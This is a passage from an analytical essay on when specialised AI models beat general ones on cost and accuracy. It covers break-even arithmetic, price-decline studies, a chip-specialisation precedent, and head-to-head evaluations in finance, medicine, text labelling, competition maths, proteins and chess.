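If the specialised model makes one extra error per hundred requests, and each error costs the insurer $1, the extra errors cost 1 cent per request. That is more than the 0.9 cents saved, so the insurer loses money at any volume. With one extra error per thousand requests, the insurer breaks even at 6.25 million requests. If each error costs $100, the model must make fewer than nine extra errors per 100,000 requests for the insurer to break even at all.

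By the same calculation, a specialised model with an error rate one percentage point lower than the general model's saves 1.9 cents per request and breaks even at 2.6 million requests. When mistakes are expensive, as with drug doses, a small difference in accuracy matters more than a large difference in price.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine accuracy and price in a single measure. The cost-of-pass is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

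cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / probability of success

A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and is right 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass, or expected cost per correct answer, of 1.25 cents. A model that costs 0.1 cent per attempt and is right only 20% of the time is cheaper by this measure, with a cost-of-pass of 0.5 cents.

To estimate this, the researchers gave each model several attempts at every problem and recorded how often it succeeded. They calculated the model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used (the fragments of text that models read and write) by the provider's prices. They also estimated what a human expert would charge, from typical pay and the time each problem takes, and assumed that the expert would be right. The table shows the lowest cost for each type of model if problems could go to the expert whenever the expert was cheaper.

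| Test | Lightweight models | Large models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

Every type of model was accurate on addition, and the cheapest won easily. On the AIME, the best reasoning model cost a fifth as much as the best lightweight model. Most of the lightweight models' cost on that test was the expert's fee for problems they couldn't solve. Taking a majority vote among three or four answers, another way to raise accuracy, didn't reduce the cost on any of the six tests.

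The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the prices are old, but the pattern is probably more durable. However, the pattern is among general models. Even GPT-4o mini, which is small and cheap, will attempt any request a user types. The results therefore support using a router, but they provide little evidence on whether to train a narrow model.

Cost-of-pass also assumes that somebody can recognise a wrong answer and try again at no cost. That is roughly true of a program that has to pass automatic tests, but not of the insurer, which may not discover a misfiled claim for weeks. For work like the insurer's, the formula with a separate cost for each mistake is a better guide.

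### What falling prices do to the saving

The insurer's calculation also assumed that the general model would always cost 1 cent. Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary enormously.

- Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level and the task. It warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist.
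- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens that models use as well as the price of each, which matters because reasoning models use so many. Between April 2024 and November 2025, they found that the cost of a given benchmark score fell five to ten times a year.
- Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which is a fall of about 47% and 36% a year.
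- Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated that the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 59%. Zhu found no fall at all in the first seven months of 2026, and couldn't establish that the price of a completed task had fallen over the period.

Much of the disagreement comes from which prices each study tracks. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues look for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu estimates how list prices change across all models on sale. The first approach better fits an insurer that only needs a certain standard and can easily switch providers.

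But sorting claims is probably easy work, and prices for easy work have fallen more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on advanced science questions. The price of the highest-scoring group fell by a factor of 31 a year, while that of the lowest-scoring group fell by a factor of 1.7, or about 41%, which is almost the same as Zhu's figure.

A falling general price puts a time limit on the saving. If the general price falls at a steady rate r, it will match the specialised price after T = ln(g/n) / r years. With q requests a year, the most that the insurer can ever save before then is

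q × [(g − n)/r − nT]

If that is less than the $50,000 it spent on adaptation, the specialised model will never pay for itself. The table applies this to the insurer, holding the specialised model's running cost at 0.1 cent.

| Yearly fall in the general model's price | Time until the two cost the same | Fewest requests a year that will repay $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Any number, given long enough |
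| 40% | 4.5 years | 3.8 million |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 12 million |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 17 million |

An insurer with 20,000 claims a day makes 7.3 million requests a year. It breaks even in nine months if the price stays constant, and in about a year if the price falls by 40% a year. If the price falls fivefold a year, the insurer never breaks even.

The table is somewhat biased against the specialist, since cheaper chips will reduce its running cost too. The insurer could also fine-tune a newer small model and reuse its old training examples, though it would have to pay for some of the adaptation again. Only buyers who are content with a fixed standard get the savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the newest frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

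Prices have fallen partly because developers spend more on training to make models cheaper to run. They may distil a large model into a small one, or train a small model on much more data than usual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times as much computing in training can reduce the computing per answer about tenfold. This saves money only if the model answers a very large number of requests, as popular general models do. High volume, which usually favours specialisation, therefore also makes general models cheaper.

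### Unknown tasks and awkward connections

Garfinkel's reasons for expecting general systems fit into the same calculation. When data is scarce, as with his Shakespearean sonnets, S is effectively infinite.

As he points out, a company may not know which tasks will come up, and this affects when it should specialise. Suppose the insurer has 20 ideas for using AI, each with a one in ten chance of attracting 10 million requests next year. Preparing 20 specialised models in advance would cost $1 million. On average, two ideas would succeed, and their models would together save $180,000. If the insurer starts with a general model, it can wait to see which ideas succeed and adapt models for those two at a cost of $100,000. Even if this takes a month, those models would still save about $165,000 of the $180,000.

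So a general system can be worth having even for a company that expects to end up with narrow ones. It is worth more the longer a specialised replacement takes to build. The insurer would rely heavily on the general model if a new specialised one took a year, but would need it only briefly if the work took an hour.

Coordination costs grow with the number of systems. Ten narrow systems form 45 pairs, and any pair that exchanges information needs an agreed format and someone to fix the connection when it breaks. A central coordinator of the kind Belova and colleagues propose would reduce this to ten connections. However, the coordinator would need about as much breadth as the airline staff who choose between specialised programs, so it would have to be a fairly general model.

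The plain-language interface that Eevee admired in GPT-3 saves money too. If connecting a narrow tool takes $2,000 of a programmer's time, that would buy 200,000 requests to the general model at 1 cent each, and few office tasks come up that often.

### How much agents could hand to small models

An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a job in several steps, usually with the help of other programs. An agent that books travel might call a model dozens of times to read a request, fill in a search form, compare prices and write a confirmation. Many of those calls are nearly identical from one trip to the next, so cheap specialised models may be able to handle them.

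In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA argue that small models should take over most of these calls. They define a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They make two numerical claims that others often repeat.

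Belcak and colleagues' first claim is that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. They cite a survey and several articles for this rather than their own measurements, and they express the saving in delay, energy and computing operations, which may not translate directly into prices. The ratio is plausible given the difference in parameters. But many large models now use a mixture of experts, so their total parameter count is a poor guide to what each answer costs.

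The second claim is that specialised small models could reliably handle about 60% of the language-model calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. All three are open-source agents. MetaGPT imitates a software company, Open Operator automates workflows and Cradle operates a computer through its screen. The researchers listed what each agent uses language models for and judged which uses were routine. In MetaGPT, for example, they thought small models could write standard code and fill in templates, but would struggle with designing a system's architecture or debugging it. The percentages are informed guesses, because the researchers report no experiment in which they replaced the models and checked whether the agents still worked.

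Even if both claims are right, the total saving is much less than tenfold. Suppose all of an agent's calls cost the same at first, and 60% of them move to a model that is ten times cheaper. The bill falls to 40% + 6% = 46% of what it was. With a model 30 times cheaper, it falls to 42%. Across the three agents, the saving ranges from 36% to about 68%, and making the small models free would raise the top figure only to 70%. The calls that stay with the large model are the hard ones, which probably use more tokens, so the true saving is likely to be smaller.

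The paper also considers other writers' objection that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can bring a small model up to the required standard, and that agents tend to break a problem into steps so simple that deep understanding adds little. Their reply is reasonable for filling in forms, but it assumes that someone has divided up the problem well.

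Another objection is that a machine is harder to keep fully busy with one kind of request than with every kind, and that a company hosting its own models needs equipment and skilled staff. Calculations of running cost often leave these costs out. Belcak and colleagues accept that this view is valid and say "the jury is still out", although they expect better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure to help. They also admit that large models have a considerable head start in investment and tools. These concessions matter a lot for the smaller insurer, but less for a company that can keep a machine busy day and night.

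The most useful part of the proposal may be its method for switching to small models. A company begins with a large general model and records the requests the agent sends it. Once it has 10,000 to 100,000 examples, it removes private information, groups similar requests and fine-tunes a small model for each common group. This deals with two of Garfinkel's problems, because the records show which tasks come up and provide the scarce training data.

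### A precedent in computer chips

Computer hardware went through a similar competition between general and specialised designs. A central processing unit (CPU) can run almost any program. A specialised chip handles fewer programs but can run them much faster, because its designers don't have to compromise. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, who study the economics of computing, modelled when a buyer should prefer the specialised chip.

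A specialised chip costs more, so the buyer could spend the same money on a series of CPUs, each faster than the last. Let the series last T years, let CPU performance grow at a rate r, and let Pₛ and Pᵤ be the starting performance of the specialised chip and the CPU. The specialised chip does more work over the whole period if

Pₛ / Pᵤ > (eʳᵀ − 1) / (rT)

The right side grows with both r and T, so a specialised chip needs a bigger advantage if CPUs are improving quickly or if few people want the chip. With fewer buyers, each pays a larger share of the design cost, and that money could have bought CPUs for many more years.

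Thompson and Spanuth assumed that designing a specialised chip costs $30 million. Between 2000 and 2004, CPU performance per dollar improved by 48% a year. At that rate, a chip 100 times as fast as a CPU would pay off if its makers produced at least 83,000, and a chip twice as fast would pay off if they produced about a million. From 2008 to 2013 the improvement slowed to 8% a year, and that slowdown alone lowered the thresholds to 15,000 and 81,000.

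The lowest thresholds look too optimistic. If only 15,000 buyers share a $30 million design cost, each pays $2,000 towards the design of a chip that costs about $50 to make. Under the model's assumptions, the same money would buy CPUs for 82 years, so the comparison holds only if somebody uses the specialised chip for that long. At a million chips, the period is a far more realistic 3.2 years. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on these extreme cases, and actual purchases moved the same way. In 2018, for the first time, specialised processors supplied more of the performance added to the world's 500 fastest supercomputers than CPUs did.

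By this standard, specialised models still find it hard to compete with general ones. A price fall of 40% a year raises performance per dollar by 67% a year, faster than CPUs improved in their best years. The five- to tenfold falls that Gundlach and colleagues found are far faster. If progress slows, as Zhu's flat prices for early 2026 might suggest, specialised models should become more competitive for the same reason that specialised chips did.

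Specialising is easier in AI than in chips for two reasons. First, fine-tuning a model costs a tiny fraction of $30 million, and a company can retrain the model when the job changes, while the design of a finished chip is fixed. Second, switching is cheaper, because changing the model behind an AI product mainly means testing the product again. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting software for a new chip at $11 per line, or more than $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines.

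Thompson and Spanuth also identified three groups of users who would be left with slowly improving CPUs: those whose work gains little from specialised hardware, those whose market is too small, and those who together have enough demand but can't coordinate. The 500-claims-a-day insurer belongs in the last two groups. They suggested that cloud computing companies could pay for specialised chips and rent them out to small users. A software supplier could likewise train one claims model for 50 small insurers, none of which could justify its own.

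Narrowness at one level can also support generality at another. The specialised processors that spread fastest were graphics chips and others suited to neural networks, and these made large general models affordable.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe a chip built around a single model architecture. They found that a leading NVIDIA processor running one small model for one user uses 1,120 times the energy that the arithmetic alone requires. Most of the excess, which they call "the price of generality", goes to the layers of software that let the processor run any model and to moving data to and from separate memory. They estimate that their chip, running a redesigned small model of the same quality, would serve twelve users with 690 times less energy per token.

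These are a company's estimates for a chip that nobody has yet manufactured, and the company says that carefully tuned software on the NVIDIA processor would cut the advantage by about half. If the real saving is even a tenth of the estimate, running costs for some specialised models could become negligible. The chip is meant to sit beside a processor running a frontier model and handle small, urgent tasks, such as screening messages for safety and drafting text for the larger model to check. Its owner could load new parameters for each job, so a new task would need a training run but not a new chip.

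### Broad training, then narrower use

The cheapest arrangement is therefore likely to be a mixture. Developers train general models because the cost can be spread across many tasks, and companies then use narrower models for the few tasks with enough volume to repay the cost of adaptation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends a similar mixture for agents, with small models for most of the work and a large model for the most difficult cases, such as long chains of reasoning or judgements that affect safety.

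This works within a single task as well as between tasks. Suppose a small model tries every request first, at 0.1 cents each, and passes one in five to a general model that costs 1 cent per request. The average cost is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 cents, 70% less than sending every request to the general model. The small model doesn't have to be as good as the general one, but there has to be a way to detect when it has failed.

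Suppose the insurer makes 30 million requests a year, with 20 million for sorting claims, 5 million for answering questions about policies, and 5,000 for each of 1,000 rarer tasks. At the earlier prices, a specialised model for claims would be worthwhile because it would cost $50,000 and save $180,000 a year. A model for policy questions would save $45,000 a year, so it would pay for itself only if general prices fell slowly. Specialised models for all the rarer tasks would cost $50 million and save a total of $45,000 a year.

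The insurer would probably specialise only in claims. Its one narrow model would then answer two-thirds of all requests, while the general model would handle 1,001 of the 1,002 tasks and, after the first year, account for $100,000 of the $120,000 spent on running both. Narrow AI would therefore appear to have won if we counted requests, but general AI would if we counted tasks or spending.

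## What happens when general and specialised systems are tested on the same work?

The insurer's choice between a general and a specialised model depended on how many extra mistakes the cheaper one would make, and those error rates were invented. Researchers have measured real error rates in finance, medicine, mathematics and other fields. Specialised models do better than general ones in some of these tests and worse in others, partly because developers build them in such different ways. Some developers train a specialised model from scratch, but many start from a general model, so their product's good results are partly due to the general model.

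### Finance

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch, using data that included the company's own archive of financial news, regulatory filings and prices. The model was less narrow than its name suggests, since it was trained on 345 billion tokens of general text as well as 363 billion tokens of financial text. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes how it beat GPT-3 at financial work, such as judging whether news about a share was good or bad and answering questions about bonds, but did less well outside finance. GPT-4 then outperformed it on specialised financial tasks and also did well on a wide range of other work. BloombergGPT never had much of a lead over the best general models, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month Bloomberg announced its model.

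Hasan and colleagues explain both results by a trade-off between generality, accuracy and simplicity, which they take from older work on scientific models. They write it as

S = 1 − (Aᵅ + Gᵅ)ᵝ

where S is simplicity, A is accuracy, G is generality, and α and β are positive constants that set the shape of the curve. If S stays fixed, a developer can raise accuracy only by giving up generality, as Bloomberg did. A developer who accepts a lower S, by using more parameters, data and computing, can raise both.

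For example, if α is 2 and β is 1, at a simplicity of 0.5 a specialist with a generality of 0.1 reaches an accuracy of 0.7, while a model with a generality of 0.5 reaches only 0.5. If the developer of the general model lets simplicity fall to 0.2, the model's accuracy rises to 0.74, higher than the specialist's on the specialist's own work. Users hardly notice the lost simplicity because a chat window hides it.

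The formula only illustrates the argument, and its quantities have no units, so it can't predict when a general model will overtake a specialist. It does suggest, though, that Bloomberg lost to a bigger budget rather than to breadth itself. In the example, a specialist that also went down to a simplicity of 0.2 would reach an accuracy of 0.89. But finance alone would then have to repay a budget like GPT-4's.

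### Answering doctors' questions

Clinical products did far better than general models in an early comparison. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) reports that general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to only 2% to 10% of the questions. OpenEvidence did so for 24%, and ChatRWD, an agent that carries out a new comparative study on demand, for 58%. The general models relied on what they had learned in training, so they could not draw on research published afterwards. OpenEvidence used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model along with the question.

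General models can now search the web too, and the two studies that disagree about OpenEvidence are both more recent. One, by Vishwanath and colleagues, most of them at NYU Langone Health in New York, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. It compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. TechTarget reported the scores. On 500 exam-style questions from MedQA, the general models got between 90.2% and 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. Claude, the weakest general model on this test, answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The gap was much wider on 500 items from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released, where the general models scored 77 to 88 out of 100 and the clinical tools 61 and 63.

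Critics found problems with both tests. MedQA is public, so the general models may have seen its answers in training. A panel of three AI models graded the answers, and Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, objected that AI graders tend to favour answers from related models. After peer reviewers raised the problem with training data, Vishwanath and colleagues added 100 unpublished questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Three physicians, from a pool of twelve, graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did better than the clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results. Rodman and another outside researcher told Spichak they found this added test the most convincing.

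OpenEvidence accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. It said they had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules required and stood by the results.

Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that OpenEvidence approached a second group of researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. Less than two weeks later, the group had posted the preprint by Feng and colleagues. None of these researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which, following a plan fixed in advance. But OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, paid the participants and emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians,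 of whom only 149 completed it.

Each physician read two anonymous answers to a question from his or her own specialty and chose the better one, or called them equal. Feng and colleagues then calculated a win difference for each system:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

For accuracy, this came to +25% for OpenEvidence, −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21% for GPT-5.5. Many of the comparisons were ties. For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in 40%. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 39%, was for the quality of its sources.

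| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished questions | 100 from NYU's internal GPT | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Physicians who graded them | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Scored each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Chose between two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Researchers typed in every question | Direct software connection |
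| Better system | General models | OpenEvidence |

In both studies, the unpublished questions came from people who already used one of the competing systems. Doctors may send different kinds of question to each system, and Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short while the OpenEvidence ones were far longer. This can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because they also disagreed about HealthBench. Feng's physicians preferred OpenEvidence on 187 HealthBench questions, with a win difference of 14% for accuracy. Newer general models don't explain the disagreement either, since both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

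How the answers were graded probably mattered more. Longer answers tended to win in Feng's study, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. When its answer was the longer one, it won on accuracy about as often as it lost. OpenEvidence kept a clear lead even when its answer was shorter, so length explains GPT-5.5's last place better than OpenEvidence's first place.

A third study, of which Rodman is a senior author, supports the clinical tools. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice, and made 1,000 variants of them. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in these cases for benefit and harm, so the researchers could count how often a system recommended something dangerous or left out something essential. In the paper's July 2026 version, four clinical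 tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and general models did so in 8.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Most of the severe errors were omissions. A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general models' results and worsened the clinical tools' results, though the clinical tools stayed ahead. Part of the clinical tools' advantage therefore seems to come from instructions that any user could write. Wu and colleagues also found that clinical products scored lower when people typed in the questions than when software sent them directly, although the two rounds took place at slightly different times. Typing in the questions may have lowered OpenEvidence's score in the NYU study. The participating companies had volunteered, and UpToDate was not among them.

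The evidence for the clinical tools is now somewhat better, but it does not show that narrow models beat general ones. OpenEvidence still hasn't disclosed its base model, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lead comes from the model and how much from the search software, medical sources and instructions. Such additions can be expensive. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were modestly more accurate than the bare models but in some settings used more than ten times as many tokens.

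The lead may also be short-lived. The commentary *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT* dismissed the NYU results as obsolete because the last tests dated from February 2026, four months before publication. By September, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, OpenEvidence was claiming a perfect score on 660 MedQA questions for its new model, Darwin, against 99.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own figures, and Darwin's lead is only two questions over Claude and six over GPT, so exam questions can no longer separate the systems.

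### Medical models and medical images

Models that developers have openly fine-tuned for medicine provide cleaner evidence, because researchers can compare each one with its own base model. *Medmarks* (2026) made this comparison across a large set of medical tests and found that medical training helped on most of them. But a newer general model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, narrowly beat one of the medical models on one set of tests, 0.559 to 0.552. The medical model still scored higher on open-ended questions, 0.476 to 0.413.

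Specialised models compare less favourably with the largest general models. In *PsychiatryBench*, the much smaller MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It did better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. On open-ended work, such as writing a plan for a patient's care, it scored 82%, while the top general models reached about 96%. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones on questions about HIV. It cautions that this doesn't prove medical fine-tuning useless, because the models also differed in age and size.

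Specialised models should have an advantage on medical images, since a general model has probably seen far more everyday photographs than retinal scans. MedGemma's developers report in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* that it beat much larger general models on medical images. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, testing 18 models on 12 datasets from radiology, pathology, dermatology and ophthalmology. Within each family, they paired a general model with a medical one of similar size and the same architecture, such as Gemma with MedGemma. Developers had made the medical versions by retraining the general design, or continuing its training, on large medical collections.

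Without further training, the medical models had an advantage mainly on the types of image they had trained on, and even there it varied between datasets. Zhong and colleagues then adapted the general models using little computation. For diagnosis, they left the model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output. For questions about images, they trained the part that connects pictures to language and a small set of added parameters. The adapted general models often matched or beat the best of the unadapted medical models.

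That comparison favours the general models, because they had been trained on the task and the medical models hadn't. But it does reflect a real choice between using a ready-made medical model and adapting a general one. When the researchers adapted both and tested them on unfamiliar types of image, the general models still often did as well or better. This suggests that heavy medical training may make a model less flexible with images the training didn't cover.

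A general model fitted with a classifier for one disease is used as a narrow system. Retraining a model on medicine as a whole before adapting it to a specific task is expensive, and this step fared worst in these tests. A hospital with a few thousand labelled scans may do better to adapt a broad base model directly to its own task.

### Sorting and labelling text

Small specialists have done best on tasks with a short list of permitted answers. One such task is relation extraction, in which a system reads a sentence such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and labels the relation between the two names as "place of birth". In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned five general models with between 360 million and 3 billion parameters for this task and tested them on nine text collections.

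They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of reported relations that are correct) with recall R (the share of true relations that the system finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a text contains 100 relations, and a system reports 80, of which 60 are correct. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.67.

On news, encyclopaedia and web text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.69, while a tuned model with only half a billion parameters reached 0.83. The tuned models can run on a single consumer graphics card, so a company could keep private documents on its own premises. RoBERTa, an older type of language model that picks a label instead of writing text, also beat both frontier models after training on the task.

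The test was fair for a buyer who has labelled examples and wants to know whether to use them, but it was a poor test of what the frontier models can do. Christou and Tsoumakas gave those models a minimal prompt with no examples, while the small models had trained on the same kind of labelled data. Every collection has its own conventions, such as when to record a place as someone's residence rather than their birthplace, and a system that hasn't seen them will lose marks for reasonable answers. The researchers say the result doesn't show that small models are intrinsically stronger, and they cite earlier work in which worked examples or written labelling rules improved the large models' performance. A fairer test would give the frontier model the same rules and a few dozen examples.

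The results on fiction and biography show how much the labels matter. On a collection labelled by people, the tuned models led GPT-5.4 by 0.92 to 0.83. The lead grew to more than 25 points when the average also included a collection of fiction labelled by GPT-4o, an older general model. The tuned models had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-5.4 may sometimes have been right when its answers differed from them.

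*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports a similar result for messages to a hospital. Researchers trained MacBERT, a model with 100 million parameters, to sort patients' requests by the hospital's own categories. It did better than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model 70 times its size, and HuatuoGPT-II, a large medical model. Neither of those models had been exposed to the hospital's data, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The result against HuatuoGPT-II is more informative because that model had far more medical knowledge than MacBERT. It lacked the hospital's administrative rules, such as how to recognise a request for a repeat prescription.

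### Mathematics and programming competitions

Specialised systems led in competition mathematics until about 2024. Google DeepMind built AlphaGeometry by training a language model from scratch on 100 million synthetic examples and pairing it with a program that makes deductions by fixed rules. In January 2024 DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, close to the average for a human gold medallist. The system could not attempt problems outside geometry.

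That July, AlphaProof and a second version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

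A year later DeepMind entered its general model, Gemini, in a reasoning mode called Deep Think. It read the problems in ordinary English, kept to the contestants' time limit and solved five of the six, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general reasoning model. The problems were new, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. DeepMind had also given Gemini extra training on mathematical solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems, so it wasn't quite an off-the-shelf general model. Still, Gemini replaced two specialised systems and the human translators. AlphaProof kept one advantage, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean, while people had to grade Gemini's.

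Programming provides a closer comparison because OpenAI tested a specialist and its general successor on the same contest. OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by training its reasoning model o1 further on programming and adding a hand-designed strategy. The system wrote 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose up to 50 to submit. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions allowed instead of 50, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

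OpenAI then ran o3, a later general reasoning model, on the same problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 scored 396 with the normal limit of 50 submissions and without the hand-designed strategy. It had learned to check its solutions by writing a slow but simple version and comparing the results with those of its faster one. In September 2025, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest. GPT-5 solved 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the last.

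General models had an unusual advantage in both fields. A computer can test a program or check a numerical answer, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems without paying people to mark them. The same training appears to improve step-by-step reasoning on other tasks, so developers have a reason to include it in their general models. OpenAI had no comparable reason to teach its models one hospital's categories.

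### Proteins and chess

AlphaFold has faced much less competition from general models, and its main rivals have been other protein models. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 from scratch on roughly 170,000 protein structures determined by experiment. At an international assessment in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to experimental results. A chatbot learns mostly from text, but this task requires the positions of thousands of atoms, which text about proteins does not provide. A general model would most naturally answer a question about a protein's structure by running AlphaFold and explaining the result.

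General models can compete directly in chess because a game can be written as text. In August 2025, the data science website Kaggle held a tournament for eight of them, and OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. His own rating peaked at 2,882, and the free chess program Stockfish is rated well above 3,000.

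If two players' ratings differ by d, the weaker one can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game. With a difference of 2,000, this comes to about one point in 100,000 games. Human and computer ratings are not on quite the same scale, so the figure is only a rough guide, and newer general models may well play better than o3 did. But Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. A language model that reasoned its way through even a small fraction of them in words would take far longer and cost far more. It could run Stockfish instead, as a grandmaster does when preparing for a match.

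### Why specialists win in some fields

The type of data explains much of the pattern. Mathematics, programming and clinical advice all come in words and symbols, which general models handle well, and skills learned in one of these fields can help in the others. Atomic positions and chess searches have much less in common with the rest of a general model's work. Medical scans fall in between because they look unlike ordinary photographs, but a general image model has already learned to detect edges, textures and shapes. Zhong and colleagues needed only light training to apply that ability to scans.

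Specialised systems also stay useful longer when the task doesn't change. The rules of chess have barely changed in a century, so work on Stockfish accumulates from year to year. A model that labels relations by a fixed scheme usually needs retraining when somebody adds a category, while a user of a general model can often describe the new category in a sentence. MacBERT would presumably need new training data if the hospital reorganised its departments.

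Private data does not always give a lasting advantage. Bloomberg lost its lead despite its unique archive, while a model using the hospital's data beat models many times larger. The archive mostly taught Bloomberg's model about finance, much of which a general model could learn elsewhere. The hospital's records defined the correct answers, which no outsider could have worked out. OpenEvidence has another kind of access, through agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* that let its software consult their articles when a question arrives (Exame, *OpenEvidence*, 2026). A rival with a better model would still need permission to use the same text.

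The remaining difference is how soon a better general model arrives. If a specialist leads by d points on a test and general models gain s points a year, the lead lasts d/s years. A five-point lead would last six months if general models gained ten points a year, and the extra accuracy would help repay the cost only if the company reached its break-even volume within that time. Progress is rarely so steady, but because a lead can be short, it matters how a developer built the specialist. Developers can move fine-tuned models and products built around a general model to a newer base fairly cheaply, but Bloomberg trained its model from scratch and would have had to pay for most of the training again.

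## What is a good-enough plateau, and was it what stopped supersonic travel?

General models can overtake a specialist only if developers keep improving them, which they will do only while customers pay for the improvement. If customers stop paying, performance may level off at a good-enough plateau. The usual example is the speed of airliners, which rose about sixfold in little more than thirty years and has not risen since around 1960.

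### Where improvement stops paying

Let V(q) be the most that users would pay for performance q, and C(q) the cost of providing it. A small improvement adds V′(q) to the value and C′(q) to the cost. These are the marginal value and the marginal cost. Improvement is worthwhile while the marginal value is higher, and it stops at the level q* where the two are equal:

V′(q*) = C′(q*), with q* < q_max

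Here q_max is the technical limit, the best performance that engineers could achieve at any price. If performance stops rising at q_max, that does not count as a good-enough plateau.

A passenger can do the same sum for a single ticket. If a supersonic flight saves three hours and costs $3,000 more, it is worth buying only for someone who values an hour at $1,000 or more. A passenger who values an hour at $100 would pay at most $300 extra.

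The marginal value of speed falls for a purely arithmetical reason. A journey of d kilometres at v kilometres per hour takes d/v hours, so one more kilometre per hour saves about d/v² hours. When the speed doubles, the time saved by each further kilometre per hour drops to a quarter. If passengers value an hour at w, airliners should settle at the speed where

w × d/v² = C′(v)

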